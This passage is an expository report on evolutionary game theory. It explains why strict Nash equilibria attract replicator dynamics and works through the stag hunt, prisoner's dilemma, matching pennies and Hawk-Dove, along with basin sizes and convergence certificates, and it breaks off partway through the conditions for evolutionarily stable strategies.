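# Why strict Nash equilibria attract the replicator dynamics, and how learning behaves in games that have none

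## Games, equilibria and the replicator equation

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gains depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by switching alone. The definition does not establish whether players who start elsewhere would ever reach an equilibrium. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s, and the theory of learning in games both study this question by modeling how play changes as successful strategies spread at the expense of unsuccessful ones.

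The replicator equation is the standard model of this spreading. In this model, play that starts near a strict Nash equilibrium, where any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, converges to that equilibrium. Many games have no strict equilibrium, and in these games play may circle, spiral outward or converge only on average.

### Strategies, best replies and strictness

In a two-player game, each player chooses from a finite list of pure strategies. The entry aᵢⱼ of the payoff matrix A is the first player's payoff when she plays strategy i and her opponent plays j. A second matrix, B, gives the opponent's payoffs in the same layout. Players may also randomize by using a mixed strategy x = (x₁, ..., xₙ), which assigns a probability to each pure strategy. A pure strategy is the special case in which one probability is 1. Against an opponent who plays the mixed strategy y, pure strategy i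 earns (Ay)ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ on average, and the mixed strategy x earns x·Ay = Σᵢ xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ.

A best reply to a strategy y is a strategy that earns at least as much against y as any other. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other. Sigmund (2011) explains in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* that every such game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

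The equilibrium is strict when each strategy is the *only* best reply to the other, so a player who deviates alone lowers their own payoff. The payoff gap is how much that player loses by switching to a given other strategy.

A strict equilibrium is always pure. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of the payoffs to the pure strategies it mixes. If it is a best reply, none of those pure strategies can earn more than the average, so none can earn less. Each is therefore also a best reply, which means the mixed strategy is not the unique best reply that a strict equilibrium requires.

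A mixed equilibrium is one in which at least one player randomizes, and it is never strict. It is also called interior if every player uses every strategy with positive probability.

### Three games

The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) sets the payoffs at 4 for sharing a stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other hunter does. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

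| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players hunting stag is a strict equilibrium with a payoff gap of 1, since a player who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is strict too, with a gap of 3. There is also an interior equilibrium in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, so that stag earns 4 × 3/4 = 3, the same as hare. The strict equilibrium with the better payoff is the riskier one. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare and so, as Skyrms points out, would hunt hare.

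In the prisoner's dilemma each player can cooperate or defect. Skyrms uses these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is strict, with a gap of 1. Both players would earn more from mutual cooperation, but strictness depends only on what a player loses by deviating alone.

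Matching pennies has two players who each show one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match, and the column player wins if they differ. (Sigmund describes the same game with fingers in place of coins, under the name "Odd or Even".)

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In matching pennies, the loser would always have won by showing the other side, so the game has no pure equilibrium and therefore no strict one. In its only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. Against an opponent who does this, heads, tails and every mixture of them earn zero on average, so a player who strays from the equilibrium strategy loses nothing and has no incentive to return.

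### How strategies spread

Now replace the two deliberating players with a large population whose members meet at random in pairs and play a game in which both sides have the same options and payoffs. Each member uses one pure strategy, and xᵢ stands for the share of the population using strategy i. The vector x, which a moment ago was one player's mixed strategy, now describes the state of a population. Strategy i earns (Ax)ᵢ on average, and the population as a whole earns x·Ax. The one-population replicator equation is

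dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

The bracket is strategy i's payoff minus the average payoff, and it gives the strategy's growth rate per user. The strategy's share grows when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Multiplying by xᵢ converts the rate per user into the change in the share. A strategy with few users therefore changes its share slowly, however high its payoff, because there are few people to copy or few parents to inherit from. If xᵢ is zero, the strategy stays absent even if it would earn more than every strategy in use, because the equation includes selection but not mutation or experimentation. A strategy that is present at the start can dwindle towards zero but never reaches it in finite time.

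With only two strategies the equation shrinks to a single line, because the average payoff is itself a mixture of the two payoffs. If x is the share of stag hunters, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

The share of stag hunters rises when it is above 3/4 and falls when it is below, so a population split evenly between stag and hare evolves to all hare. Skyrms concludes that a population cannot get from hunting hare to hunting stag under this dynamics.

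Matching pennies does not fit this setting, because one role wins by matching and the other by differing. Each role needs its own population, with shares x in one and y in the other, and members of one population meet only members of the other. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, write the two-population equations as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay],

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(Bᵀx)ⱼ − x·By],

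where (Bᵀx)ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ is what strategy j earns in the second role. The factors mean what they meant before. The difference is that a strategy's payoff now depends on the other population alone. The same equations can describe two individual learners, in which case xᵢ is the probability with which the first learner currently plays i.

### Where the equation comes from

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price studied animal conflicts in 1973 and proposed the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a small group of mutants cannot invade. Their definition included no equation for how the population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) supplied one in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They assumed that offspring inherit their parent's strategy and that the number of individuals using strategy i grows exponentially at a rate equal to the strategy's current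 payoff. The total population then grows at the average payoff. Since a strategy's share is its number divided by the total, the share grows at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff, which is the replicator equation.

Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the same differential equation had already appeared in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. They credit its name to a 1983 paper by Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund. Stadler and Stadler trace the word "replicator" to Richard Dawkins. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) still uses the equation as the standard model.

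The replicator equation can also be derived from imitation, without births or deaths, as William Sandholm does in the handbook chapter *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics* (2015). Every so often, an agent looks at another agent picked at random. If the other's strategy earns more, the first agent adopts it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Adding up the expected switches into and out of each strategy gives the replicator equation. In this derivation, the factor xᵢ is the chance of meeting someone who uses strategy i.

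The replicator equation is smooth and deterministic, but a real population is finite and changes partly by chance. Over any fixed period, a large enough population of such imitators stays close to the equation's path with probability near one. This guarantee does not extend to infinite time.

### The log-ratio identity

One consequence of the equation does much of the work in proofs about it. Divide both sides of the one-population equation by xᵢ, assuming it is positive. The left side becomes the rate of change of the logarithm of xᵢ:

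d/dt ln xᵢ = (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax.

Write the same line for another strategy j and subtract. The average payoff appears in both lines and cancels, leaving

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ⱼ.

The logarithm of the ratio of two strategies' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. Other strategies affect this rate only through those two payoffs. Sigmund states the result for the ratio itself and calls it the quotient rule. With two populations, the identity holds in each. The payoff difference is (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ₖ for strategies i and k of the first population and (Bᵀx)ⱼ − (Bᵀx)ₗ for strategies j and l of the second.

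In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoff difference between cooperating and defecting is −1 whatever the population's mix of strategies. The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. A population that starts with 99 cooperators for every defector has 99 defectors for every cooperator after 2 ln 99, or about 9.2, units of time.

When the payoff difference between two strategies varies over time, the ratio of their population shares at time T equals the starting ratio multiplied by the exponential of the payoff difference accumulated up to T. The same form appears in learning algorithms. Because the ratio depends only on payoff differences, adding the same amount to every strategy's payoff doesn't change it.

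### Stability and attraction

A population that starts exactly at a rest point stays there. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point because all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. Every state in which the whole population uses one strategy is also a rest point, because there is no other strategy to copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperators is therefore at rest, but defectors would take over if they made up even 1% of it. To tell whether a rest point is stable, we need to know what happens after a small disturbance.

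A rest point is stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close. Formally, for every neighbourhood U of the point, there is a neighbourhood V of the point such that play starting in V never leaves U. A rest point is attracting if play that starts close enough converges to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attracting. Weibull's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995) describes stability as the absence of any push away from the point, and asymptotic stability as also requiring a local pull towards it.

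The bottom of a bowl is asymptotically stable for a marble slowed by friction, because the marble returns to rest there after a nudge. Without friction, the marble rolls back and forth forever but never climbs higher than where it started, so the bottom is neutrally stable, meaning stable but not attracting. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is unstable, as is the mixture of three-quarters stag hunters in the one-population stag hunt.

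A rest point can be attracting without being stable. The frictionless bowl illustrates the opposite case, and Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, gives an example of this one. Everything on a circle moves clockwise, except at one point where motion stops. If θ is the clockwise angle from that point, the rule dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ produces this motion. Every starting position leads to the rest point in the end, so it is attracting. But a point that starts just past it has to go almost all the way round, passing the far side of the circle on the way. This happens however small the initial displacement is, so the rest point is not stable.

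The meaning of "stable" has shifted over the years. Taylor and Jonker call an equilibrium stable when nearby trajectories converge to it, which is called attraction in this report.

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which play converges to it. In the one-population stag hunt, play converges to all-hare from any share of stag hunters below 3/4 and to all-stag from any share above it. Both states are asymptotically stable, but all-hare, which has the lower payoff, has a basin three times as wide.

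### Current play and the time average

"Convergence" can refer to two different things. Current play is the strategies in use at a given moment, x(t), which the learning literature calls the last iterate. The time average is the average of everything used so far:

z(T) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ x(t) dt.

If current play converges, the time average converges to the same point, but the time average can also converge when current play does not. For example, if a player's probability of heads swings evenly between 20 and 80 percent forever, its time average approaches 50 percent, but the probability itself never settles. Averages can also hide correlation between the players' choices. If both players in matching pennies show heads for an hour and then tails for an hour, each player's average equals the equilibrium mix, even though the row player has won every round.

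The log-ratio identity explains why time averages under the replicator equation so often approach an equilibrium. Suppose every strategy's share stays above some positive floor forever. The logarithm of the ratio of any two shares then stays bounded, so its total change over time T, divided by T, goes to zero as T grows. By the identity, that quotient is the average payoff difference between the two strategies, so all strategies earn the same on average in the long run. Payoffs are linear in the shares, so every strategy also earns the same against the time-averaged state. That state is therefore an interior equilibrium in the limit, even if current play keeps circling.

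The argument holds only if every share stays above some positive lower bound. When play keeps swinging closer to the edge, where some shares approach zero, their logarithms are unbounded, and Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the time average need not converge either.

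## Why play near a strict equilibrium converges to it

Near a strict equilibrium, current play itself converges, so there is no need for time averages. At the equilibrium, every other strategy earns less than the equilibrium strategy. Payoffs change only gradually as the populations' shares change, so this remains true when play is slightly off the equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, when one strategy earns less than another, its share shrinks relative to the other's. The equilibrium strategy's share therefore grows, and play moves closer to the equilibrium.

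### The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory

This result is one of four statements that link Nash equilibria to the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund give them for one population, under the name "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory". (The better-known folk theorem of game theory concerns repeated games and is a different result.) Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, list the same four for games in which each role has its own population or learner:

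1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
3. If play starts with every strategy in use and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The third and fourth statements share a proof. Suppose that z is not a Nash equilibrium, but that play starts with every strategy in use and stays near z forever, either because it converges to z or because z is stable. Then some strategy i in use at z earns less at z than another strategy k. By continuity, i earns less than k by at least a fixed amount δ > 0 at every state close enough to z. The log-ratio identity then makes the ratio of i's share to k's share shrink at least as fast as exp(−δt), so i's share goes to zero. But i has a positive share at z, so play cannot have stayed near z.

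These statements do not all hold in reverse. A population made up entirely of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma is at rest but not at a Nash equilibrium. And some Nash equilibria are neither stable nor the limit of any path that starts with every strategy in use. Suppose two players, one from each of two populations, each say yes or no, and both earn 1 if both say yes and 0 otherwise. Both saying no is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if some members of each population say yes, then yes earns more than no in both populations, and play moves to everyone saying yes, however few said it at the start.

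Hofbauer and Sigmund note that, for one population, the converses of all four statements are false. For two populations, the converse of the second statement does hold, so only a strict equilibrium can be asymptotically stable.

### The proof for two populations

Number the strategies so that the equilibrium strategy is strategy 1 in both roles. The payoff gaps are

gᵢ = a₁₁ − aᵢ₁ in the first population, for each i other than 1,

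hⱼ = b₁₁ − b₁ⱼ in the second, for each j other than 1.

Strictness means that all of these numbers are positive.

Step 1 is to find out how far the second population can stray before strategy 1 stops being the best reply in the first. When the second population is in state y, strategy 1 leads strategy i by

(Ay)₁ − (Ay)ᵢ = gᵢy₁ + Σⱼ (a₁ⱼ − aᵢⱼ)yⱼ,

where the sum runs over the second population's other strategies. Some terms in the sum may be negative. Let M be the most that strategy 1 ever loses to an alternative against a single opposing strategy, or zero if it never loses. Then the sum is at least −M(1 − y₁), and the lead is at least gᵢy₁ − M(1 − y₁). This is positive whenever

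y₁ > M/(gᵢ + M).

This condition is easy to meet when the gap is large or M is small. The same calculation works for the second population with the roles exchanged. We can therefore pick a small ε such that, whenever x₁ and y₁ are both above 1 − ε, every alternative in either population earns less than strategy 1 by at least half of that alternative's payoff gap. These states form a box around the equilibrium in which strategy 1 is the only best reply in both roles.

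Step 2 shows that play can't leave the box. The replicator equation for strategy 1 can be rewritten as

dx₁/dt = x₁ Σᵢ xᵢ[(Ay)₁ − (Ay)ᵢ],

which is x₁ times the average lead of strategy 1 over the strategies in use. In the box all these leads are positive, so x₁ rises until it reaches 1, and so does y₁. To leave the box, one of the two shares would have to fall to 1 − ε. But both shares rise for as long as play is in the box, so neither can be the first to fall. The argument has to treat the two populations together, because x₁ is only certain to rise while y₁ is high, and y₁ is only certain to rise while x₁ is high.

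The argument also works for any smaller ε, so there are arbitrarily small boxes that play never leaves once it starts inside them, which is the definition of stability.

Step 3 is convergence. In the box, the log-ratio identity gives

d/dt ln(xᵢ/x₁) = (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₁ ≤ −gᵢ/2.

The ratio of strategy i's share to strategy 1's share therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−gᵢt/2). Since x₁ is at most 1, xᵢ also goes to zero. The same holds for every alternative in both populations, so x₁ and y₁ go to 1. The equilibrium is therefore attracting as well as stable, which completes the proof.

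Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove the theorem in nearly the same way, but they track each strategy's accumulated payoff, which they call its score. Under the replicator equation, the difference between two scores is the log-ratio of the two strategies' shares. Because the scores don't depend on how players turn them into choices, the proof also works for a large family of other learning rules.

### How fast play converges

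The factor of one half in step 3 was only for convenience. As y₁ approaches 1, strategy 1's lead over strategy i approaches the full gap gᵢ, and the rate of decay approaches gᵢ too. In fact the difference between the lead and the gap is at most a constant times 1 − y₁, which itself decays exponentially. The total difference over all time is therefore finite, and for large t

xᵢ(t) ≈ Cᵢ exp(−gᵢt),

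where the constant Cᵢ depends on the starting point. So a strategy that costs its users 2 per encounter disappears twice as fast as one that costs them 1, and the total share of all the alternatives in a population eventually shrinks at the rate of the smallest gap.

A linear approximation of the equation at the equilibrium gives the same rates. Take the shares of the alternatives, x₂ to xₙ and y₂ to yₘ, as coordinates, so that all of them are zero at the equilibrium. The equation for xᵢ is xᵢ times a growth rate, and at the equilibrium the growth rate is aᵢ₁ − a₁₁, or −gᵢ. If we keep only terms of first order in the small shares, the equations separate:

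dxᵢ/dt ≈ −gᵢxᵢ, dyⱼ/dt ≈ −hⱼyⱼ.

The matrix of this linear system is diagonal, and its eigenvalues are the negatives of the payoff gaps. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, use the standard criterion for such systems: a rest point is exponentially stable exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Exponential stability means the distance to the rest point shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential. A state in which each population uses a single strategy is therefore exponentially stable exactly when all its payoff gaps are positive, that is, when it is a strict equilibrium.

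Each eigenvalue is also the growth rate of a strategy when it is rare. In a population of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, the eigenvalue for defection is +1, so a few defectors multiply. An eigenvalue of zero means that payoffs tie, and then the linear approximation doesn't determine whether the equilibrium is stable.

### Ties and missing strategies

We can see why strictness matters in a game where one player is indifferent at the equilibrium. The column player earns 1 from left and 0 from right, whatever the row player does. The row player earns the same from top and bottom if the column player chooses left.

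| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top and left form a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one. If the whole column population plays left, top and bottom earn the same, so the row population keeps whatever mixture it has. These states form an entire edge of rest points. Some are arbitrarily close to the top-left equilibrium, but play that starts at one of them never gets any closer.

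Play that starts off the edge doesn't reach the equilibrium either, so the equilibrium, though stable, does not attract nearby play. Let x be the share playing top and y the share playing left. Top earns more than bottom only against opponents who play right, and these disappear fast enough that top's total advantage over all time is finite. By the log-ratio identity, the odds x/(1 − x) grow at the rate 1 − y, and over infinite time they grow by a factor of exactly 1/y(0). If 90% start on top and 90% on left, the odds on top rise from 9 to 1 toward 10 to 1, and top's share approaches 10/11, or about 91%.

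The whole edge does attract, though. For games with ties, Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a replacement for the strict equilibrium called a strict equilibrium set. This is a set of Nash equilibria such that any player who switches to another best reply stays inside the set. The edge qualifies because every mixture of top and bottom is a best reply to left, and left is the only best reply to each of those mixtures. Under the two-population equation, a set of rest points is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium set.

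Ties are rare if we pick payoffs at random, but common in games where players move in sequence, because two strategies that differ only in their response to a move nobody makes earn the same payoff.

The proof also requires the equilibrium strategy to be present, which is always true near the equilibrium because x₁ and y₁ are close to 1. Farther away, the strategy may be absent from a population at the start. It then stays absent, which can also decide the outcome in the other population. If nobody in the row population hunts stag, stag earns nothing in the column population, which shifts to hare even if 99% of its members hunt stag at the start. Real populations and learners sometimes try new strategies, so conclusions that depend on a strategy being completely absent may not hold for them.

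### The stag hunt with two populations

In the stag hunt, let x be the share of stag hunters in the row population and y their share in the column population. With 4 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hare, the replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 3),

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 3).

If the two populations start with equal shares, they stay equal, and both follow the one-population equation.

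The theorem applies at both strict equilibria, and their payoff gaps give the rates of decay. Near all-stag, the share of hare hunters decays at rate 1, so it falls by a factor of 100 in about 4.6 (ln 100) units of time. Near all-hare, the share of stag hunters decays at rate 3, so the same reduction takes a third as long.

The condition from step 1 of the proof also gives the size of the box. Hunting stag earns at most 3 less than hunting hare and has a gap of 1, so M/(g + M) is 3/4. If x and y both start above 3/4, play converges to all-stag. If both start below 3/4, both fall, and play converges to all-hare. If one share starts above 3/4 and the other below, the signs of the two equations don't determine where play ends up.

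A conserved quantity settles these cases. Divide the first equation by x(1 − x) and multiply it by 4x − 3, then do the same to the second with x and y exchanged. The right-hand sides are now equal, so

(4x − 3)/(x(1 − x)) · dx/dt = (4y − 3)/(y(1 − y)) · dy/dt.

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

x³(1 − x) / [y³(1 − y)]

keeps its starting value forever. At the interior equilibrium, where both shares are 3/4, it equals 1. Any path that converges to the interior equilibrium must therefore also have the value 1. The equation x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y) has two solution curves. One is the diagonal x = y, along which play moves away from the interior equilibrium. The other slopes downward from the corner (0, 1) through (3/4, 3/4) to the corner (1, 0), and along it play moves towards the interior equilibrium. This second curve is the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

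If 90% of the row population and 60% of the column population hunt stag at the start, stag earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 in the row population, less than hare, so x falls. In the column population stag earns 3.6, more than hare, so y rises. The outcome depends on whether y rises above 3/4 before x falls below it. At x = 0.9 the basin boundary lies near y = 0.54, so this start is on the stag side. The conserved quantity also gives the lowest value x reaches, about 0.86, which occurs when y reaches 3/4. After that both shares rise to 1.

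If only half of the column population hunts stag at the start, both populations end up hunting hare. The column population's share of stag hunters rises to about 62%, but by then x has fallen to 3/4, and both shares fall from there. If nearly everyone in one population hunts stag at the start, both can end up hunting stag even when few in the other do. When 99.9% of the row population hunts stag, a little over 10% of the column population is enough.

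### How large the basins are

The basin of attraction of a strict equilibrium always includes a neighborhood of the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't give the size of the basin. When there are several strict equilibria, it also doesn't determine which one play will reach from a given start outside the boxes. As Golman and Page (2009) point out in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, an equilibrium can be stable even if its basin is a tiny part of the state space.

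In the stag hunt we can calculate the basins exactly. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, did so for a version that pays 5 for sharing a stag, 4 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 2 when both hunt hare. They found the basin boundary from a conserved quantity and integrated the area beneath it. All-hare attracts about 73.6% of starting points and all-stag 26.4%, and the starts that lead to the interior equilibrium have zero area. For the payoffs used here, the same integral gives all-hare a share of

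1/4 + 3π/16 ≈ 0.839,

which leaves about 16% for all-stag. With a single population the shares were 75% and 25%, so splitting the population in two makes the equilibrium with the better payoff harder to reach.

These areas are probabilities only if every starting point is equally likely. On that assumption, Panageas and Piliouras judge a game by its average outcome, weighting each equilibrium by the size of its basin. In this stag hunt, the average payoff is about 3.16 per player, much closer to the 3 each gets from hunting hare than to the 4 each could get if all hunted stag.

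Other ways of predicting the outcome don't require knowing the whole basin. In a symmetric game like the stag hunt, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its strategy is the best reply to an opponent who picks either option with equal probability. *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2015) compares this criterion with two others based on the replicator equation. An equilibrium is centroid dominant if play reaches it from the state in which all strategies have equal shares, and basin dominant if its basin is the largest. In the stag hunt, the hare equilibrium meets all three criteria.

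With more than two strategies, the size of a basin can depend heavily on the learning rule. Golman and Page compare the replicator equation with best-response dynamics, in which a small fraction of the population switches at every moment to whichever strategy is currently best. The two rules always produce the same basins in symmetric games with two strategies, but Golman and Page construct games with three strategies in which they lead to different strict equilibria from almost every start.

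In one of these games, strategy 1 earns 1 against itself, −10 against strategy 2 and −0.1 against strategy 3. Strategy 2 earns 2 against itself and against strategy 3, but −998 against strategy 1. Strategy 3 always earns 0. Universal use of strategy 1 is a strict equilibrium, and so is universal use of strategy 2. If all three strategies start with equal shares, strategy 3 is the best reply, because the other two have negative average payoffs. Under best-response dynamics, everyone who switches therefore adopts strategy 3, and the share using strategy 1 shrinks. Once that share falls below about 1 in 500, strategy 2 becomes the best reply, and the whole population moves to it. Under the replicator equation, strategy 2 does so badly at the start that it almost vanishes at once. Strategy 1 then earns 1 against itself and loses only 0.1 against strategy 3, so it takes over. Both equilibria satisfy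 the theorem's condition under both rules, but the theorem doesn't predict which one a population will reach.

Russell and colleagues find a similar gap between stability and reach in a single population playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each member follows a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection, with the last action repeated forever, and both players restart their sequences whenever their actions differ. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 per round, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 5. Two patient players who both defect twice and then cooperate forever earn close to 3 per round on average. A player who instead defects in the third round triggers a restart each time, and so earns 1, 1 and 5 over and over, an average of 7/3. The initial defection, which Russell and colleagues call a hazing period, protects the cooperation that follows because a cheater has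 to go through it again.

When sequences are long, many form strict equilibria, all of which are exponentially stable. Sequences with a longer hazing period than necessary yield lower payoffs because players defect for more rounds, but these sequences have larger basins of attraction than the best ones.

### Testing a single starting point

Games with more than two strategies per player usually have no simple formula for the basin boundary. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, gives a test that can prove convergence from a particular starting point without following play forward. The test extends the stag hunt calculation to any two-player game with a strict equilibrium.

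The test reduces each population's state to a single number. For the first population, let X be the smallest of the log-ratios ln(x₁/xᵢ) over all alternatives i. X measures how far the equilibrium strategy is ahead of the most common alternative. Let Y be the corresponding number for the second population. Play converges to the equilibrium if X and Y both go to infinity.

By the log-ratio identity, X grows at least at the rate F(Y), where F(Y) is the smallest lead in payoff that strategy 1 could have over any alternative, given the value of Y. Likewise, Y grows at least at a rate G(X). Both functions can only increase or stay level as their arguments grow, since the equilibrium strategy is safer in one population when it is more common in the other. If we replace the two lower bounds by equalities, we get a pair of equations,

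dX/dt = F(Y), dY/dt = G(X),

which has a conserved quantity for the same reason as the stag hunt.

Hirota builds the certificate from this quantity. Let X₀ be the threshold above which G is positive, and Y₀ the threshold above which F is positive. (The general definition also covers games where a threshold is missing.) The certificate is

E = ∫ |G(s)| ds from X₀ to X + ∫ |F(s)| ds from Y₀ to Y.

Each population adds to E if it is past its threshold and subtracts from E if it falls short. If E is positive, play converges to the equilibrium.

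Suppose X is short of its threshold and Y is past it. Then F is positive and G is negative. The gain in the first integral is at least as large as any loss in the second, so E cannot fall. While E is positive, Y must stay well past its threshold to outweigh X's negative contribution. This keeps F above a fixed positive number, so X keeps growing until it passes its own threshold. From then on both numbers rise. A path with positive E never has both numbers short of their thresholds, because E would then be negative.

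In the stag hunt, with all-stag as the target and x above 3/4 and y below it, the certificate becomes

E = ln[y³(1 − y)] − ln[x³(1 − x)].

E is about 0.17 for the start (0.9, 0.6), which leads to stag, and about −0.15 for (0.9, 0.5), which leads to hare. Hirota proves that in every game with two strategies per player and two strict equilibria that differ in both players' choices, E is positive exactly on the basin. With more strategies, F and G are worst-case bounds, so a positive E still guarantees convergence but a negative E does not rule it out.

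Hirota's main example adds a fourth action, coordination, to rock-paper-scissors. If both players choose coordination, each gets 2. If only one does, both get 0. If neither does, they play rock-paper-scissors, with 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Both choosing coordination is a strict equilibrium with a gap of 2 for each player. To meet the threshold in either population, coordination must be at least 1.5 times as common as each of the other actions.

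At the start, only 10% of the row population choose coordination and 70% choose scissors, so the row population is far short of the threshold. In the column population, more than 96% choose coordination, 32 times as many as choose rock, the next most common action. Because so many in the row population choose scissors, rock earns the column population 1.45 and coordination only 0.2, the lowest payoff of its four actions, so coordination's share there falls at first. But E is about 1.18, so play converges to coordination in both populations. Coordination earns the row population so much that it passes its threshold before coordination loses its lead in the column population.

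Coordination does not take over from every starting point. If a share α of each population plays coordination and the rest split equally between rock, paper and scissors, coordination earns 2α and each of the other actions earns 1 − α. Coordination therefore dies out when α is below 1/3.

Hirota also measured how much of the basin the certificate covers in random games. For each number of strategies from two to six, the experiment used 100 games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each game had at least one strict equilibrium, one of which was chosen as the target, and was tested from 2,000 random starting points. The table compares the basin, estimated by numerical simulation, with the starting points where both populations are past their thresholds and those where the certificate is positive. The last column counts starting points where at least one of 16 versions of the certificate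 is positive. These versions set different thresholds for different rivals, with stricter limits on the most damaging ones.

| Strategies per player | Basin | Both past threshold | Certificate | Any of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 62.6% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 13.1% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

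As the number of strategies grows, the basin remains large, but the part of it that the certificate can identify shrinks quickly. The 16 versions together cover about two thirds of the basin with three strategies, a fifth with four and a twentieth with five. Coverage falls because the bounds are worst-case. With more strategies, the other population's mixture can be unfavorable in more ways, and F and G have to allow for all of them at once. The basin figures for the larger games may be too low, because with six strategies about 30% of starting points had reached no strict equilibrium when the simulation stopped. Hirota suggests that play from these points may be cycling or converging very slowly.

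The certificate is more useful when applied during play. Every path that converges to a strict equilibrium eventually enters the region where E is positive, because this region includes every starting point that has all strategies in use and is close enough to the equilibrium. In a second experiment, Hirota measured how early this happens in games with five strategies per player. At least one of the 16 certificates had turned positive after a median of 11.5 units of time, while both populations were past their thresholds after a median of 30.6.

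## Whether anything other than a strict equilibrium can attract

Every strict equilibrium attracts nearby play under the replicator equation. A mixed equilibrium can also attract when a single population plays against itself, but only strict equilibria can when each role has its own population or its own learner. In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, play moves toward the mixed equilibrium when there is one population and away from it when there are two.

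### Hawk-Dove in one population

Two animals compete for a resource worth 2. A hawk fights for it. A dove shares it with another dove and gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, one wins the resource and the other is injured and gets −4, so each hawk's expected payoff is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

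The best reply to a hawk is dove, and the best reply to a dove is hawk. Neither strategy is a best reply to itself, so a population in which everyone does the same thing is not at equilibrium. If a share x of the population plays hawk, hawks earn 2 − 3x on average and doves earn 1 − x. These are equal at x = 1/2, the only equilibrium of the one-population game. The replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

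The share of hawks, x, rises when it is below 1/2 and falls when it is above, so play converges to the half-half mix whenever both strategies are present at the start. For a small deviation u = x − 1/2, the equation becomes du/dt ≈ −u/2. The eigenvalue is −1/2, so the deviation shrinks by a factor of 100 in about 9.2 units of time.

Hawk and dove earn the same at the mix, so no individual has a reason to return to it. The mix still attracts because each strategy does worse relative to the other as it becomes more common. If too many animals play hawk, hawks meet other hawks more often and earn less than doves.

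### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The evolutionarily stable strategy of Maynard Smith and Price covers both kinds of pull. Suppose every member of a population plays p, which may be pure or mixed, and then a small share ε switches to another strategy q. Everyone now meets p with probability 1 − ε and q with probability ε, so p earns more than q by

(1 − ε)(p·Ap − q·Ap) + ε(p·Aq − q·Aq).

When ε is small, the first term decides the sign unless it is zero, and then the second term does. So p drives out every small enough invasion if it meets two conditions for every other strategy q:

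1. q·Ap ≤ p·Ap.
2. If q·Ap = p·Ap, then q·Aq < p·Aq.

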